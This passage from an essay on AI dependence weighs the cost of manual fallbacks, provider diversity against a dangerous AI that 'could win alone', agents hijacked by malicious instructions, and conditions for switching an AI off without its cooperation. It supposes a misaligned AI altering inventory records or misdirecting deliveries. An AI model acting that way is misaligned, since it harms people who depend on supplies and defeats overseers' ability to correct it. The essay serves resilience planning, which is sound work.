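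The objection is strong against a country that wants to match the best American models, but weaker against one that wants a fallback, because planning food deliveries for a few weeks may not require the best model. A somewhat outdated model running on computers inside the country could be enough, as long as someone has already connected it to the delivery companies' systems.

A successful national model could also make its own country easier to paralyse, even though national systems make humanity as a whole harder to paralyse. Four days before the June order, Constantin (2026) reported in *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* that the British company Cosine had signed up the telephone network operator BT, the bank HSBC, the weapons maker BAE and others to help build a model called Lumen Sovereign. If all three came to run their operations on it, Britain would depend less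 on the United States, but its communications, finance and defense would share one model.

### Costs and objections

Fallbacks are expensive, and the organizations that pay for them get only part of the benefit. Suppose a freight company could keep a manual planning team for $2 million a year, and a long AI outage without one would cost it $100million. The team pays for itself only if the chance of such an outage is above 2 percent a year. If the outage would also cost the company's customers $900 million, society as a whole benefits from the team if the chance is above 0.2 percent. When the chance is between 0.2 and 2 percent, a sensible company will not pay for the team even though society would benefit from it, which is a good argument for rules or subsidies.

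A fallback may also be less safe than the system it replaces. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, found that AI agents built on even the most secure DeepSeek model it tested were, on average, 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their tasks. The US government is hardly neutral about Chinese AI, and newer models may do better. Still, a hospital that switched to a weak local model in a crisis could avoid an outage but become easier to attack.

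More providers also mean more chances that one of them builds a dangerous system. If each independently has a 1 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of ten does is about 10 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Whether ten providers are safer than one depends on how much damage a single dangerous system can do. Suppose a dangerous AI would certainly paralyse a country that relied on it alone, but would have a smaller chance, q, of paralysing a country with ten providers. With ten, the country's total risk is then about 10 × 1 percent × q, so ten providers are safer only if q is below about 10 percent.

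For an AI that schedules a tenth of the country's freight, q may well be below 10 percent. For an AI that could defeat everyone else by itself, q would be close to 100 percent, and having ten providers would make the country about ten times less safe. Diversity is therefore a much better defense against breakdowns and moderately capable AI than against an AI that could win alone.

The most practical objection is that people neglect fallbacks they never use. Staff leave, passwords expire, and someone changes a file format without telling the person who maintains the old spreadsheet. In 2017 the software company GitLab accidentally deleted part of its main database and found that none of its five backup methods was working properly. It recovered from a copy that an engineer happened to have made about six hours earlier.

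Reliability engineers estimate this danger with a simple formula. If hidden faults appear at a rate of λ per year, and staff test for and repair them every T years, the fallback is broken about λT/2 of the time. For a fallback that breaks once every four years on average, that is roughly 12 percent of the time with yearly tests and 1 percent with monthly tests. If nobody tests it for ten years, there is about a 92 percent chance (1 − e^(−2.5)) that it won't work when someone needs it.

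If Christiano's scenario is right, a working fallback could also deter an attack, a benefit these calculations don't include. It might therefore be worth maintaining even if nobody ever used it.

### What makes a fallback real

In their October 2026 failure-mode analysis, Sienicki and Sienicki argue that people should ask whether delegation "remains reversible in practice", rather than whether they still have a nominal right to withdraw it. An organization may have the legal authority to stop an AI and physical access to the machines, but still be unable to stop it for lack of a workable alternative. The Pentagon was close to this position with Claude. The president could ban it in a day, but the military took months to replace it.

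According to Sienicki and Sienicki, people can intervene effectively only if they can observe what the AI is doing, can find and isolate the systems involved, and have the authority to act. Effective intervention also depends on how many important functions rely on the AI and whether an independent fallback exists. They add that redundancy can backfire, because extra copies of a dangerous system make it harder to stop. Their list is conceptual and includes no measurements or score that a port or a bank could use to check whether it passes.

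Together with the record of outages and exercises, it suggests what an organization would have to demonstrate before anyone should count on its fallback.

1. Named people can switch the AI off without its cooperation or its provider's.
2. The fallback doesn't need the same cloud, login system, network or foreign government's permission as the AI.
3. It starts before stocks run out or people come to harm.
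4. It can do the essential work even when other organizations are using their fallbacks too.
5. It can run for weeks without exhausting the staff.
6. It starts from records that the AI could not have altered.
7. The ordinary staff have recently done all this at a time they didn't choose.

Unloading ships by hand for eight hours on a quiet Sunday shows very little about whether a port could function without a shared AI. The port's best people may have volunteered for the exercise, neighboring ports were working normally, and everyone could rest on Monday.

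The condition about records matters most if the AI is misaligned. When an AI stops working, dispatchers can start from its latest list of what is in each warehouse. If they have switched it off because they no longer trust it, the list may be wrong too, and they could send trucks to collect food that isn't there. An exercise that only turns the AI off won't reveal this problem. The port or freight company also needs records kept separately from the AI, or enough people to count the stock.

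One way to meet several of these conditions is to always keep part of the fallback in use. A freight company with 20 depots could have a different one plan its deliveries by hand each week. Each depot would then practice about every 20 weeks, and the company would lose only about 5 percent of the AI's benefit. By the formula, a fallback that breaks once every four years would be out of order about 5 percent of the time. Large differences between the manual plans and the AI's might also reveal that the AI had begun to misdirect deliveries. The rotation wouldn't show whether all 20 depots could work by hand in the same week, so the company would occasionally have to test that too.
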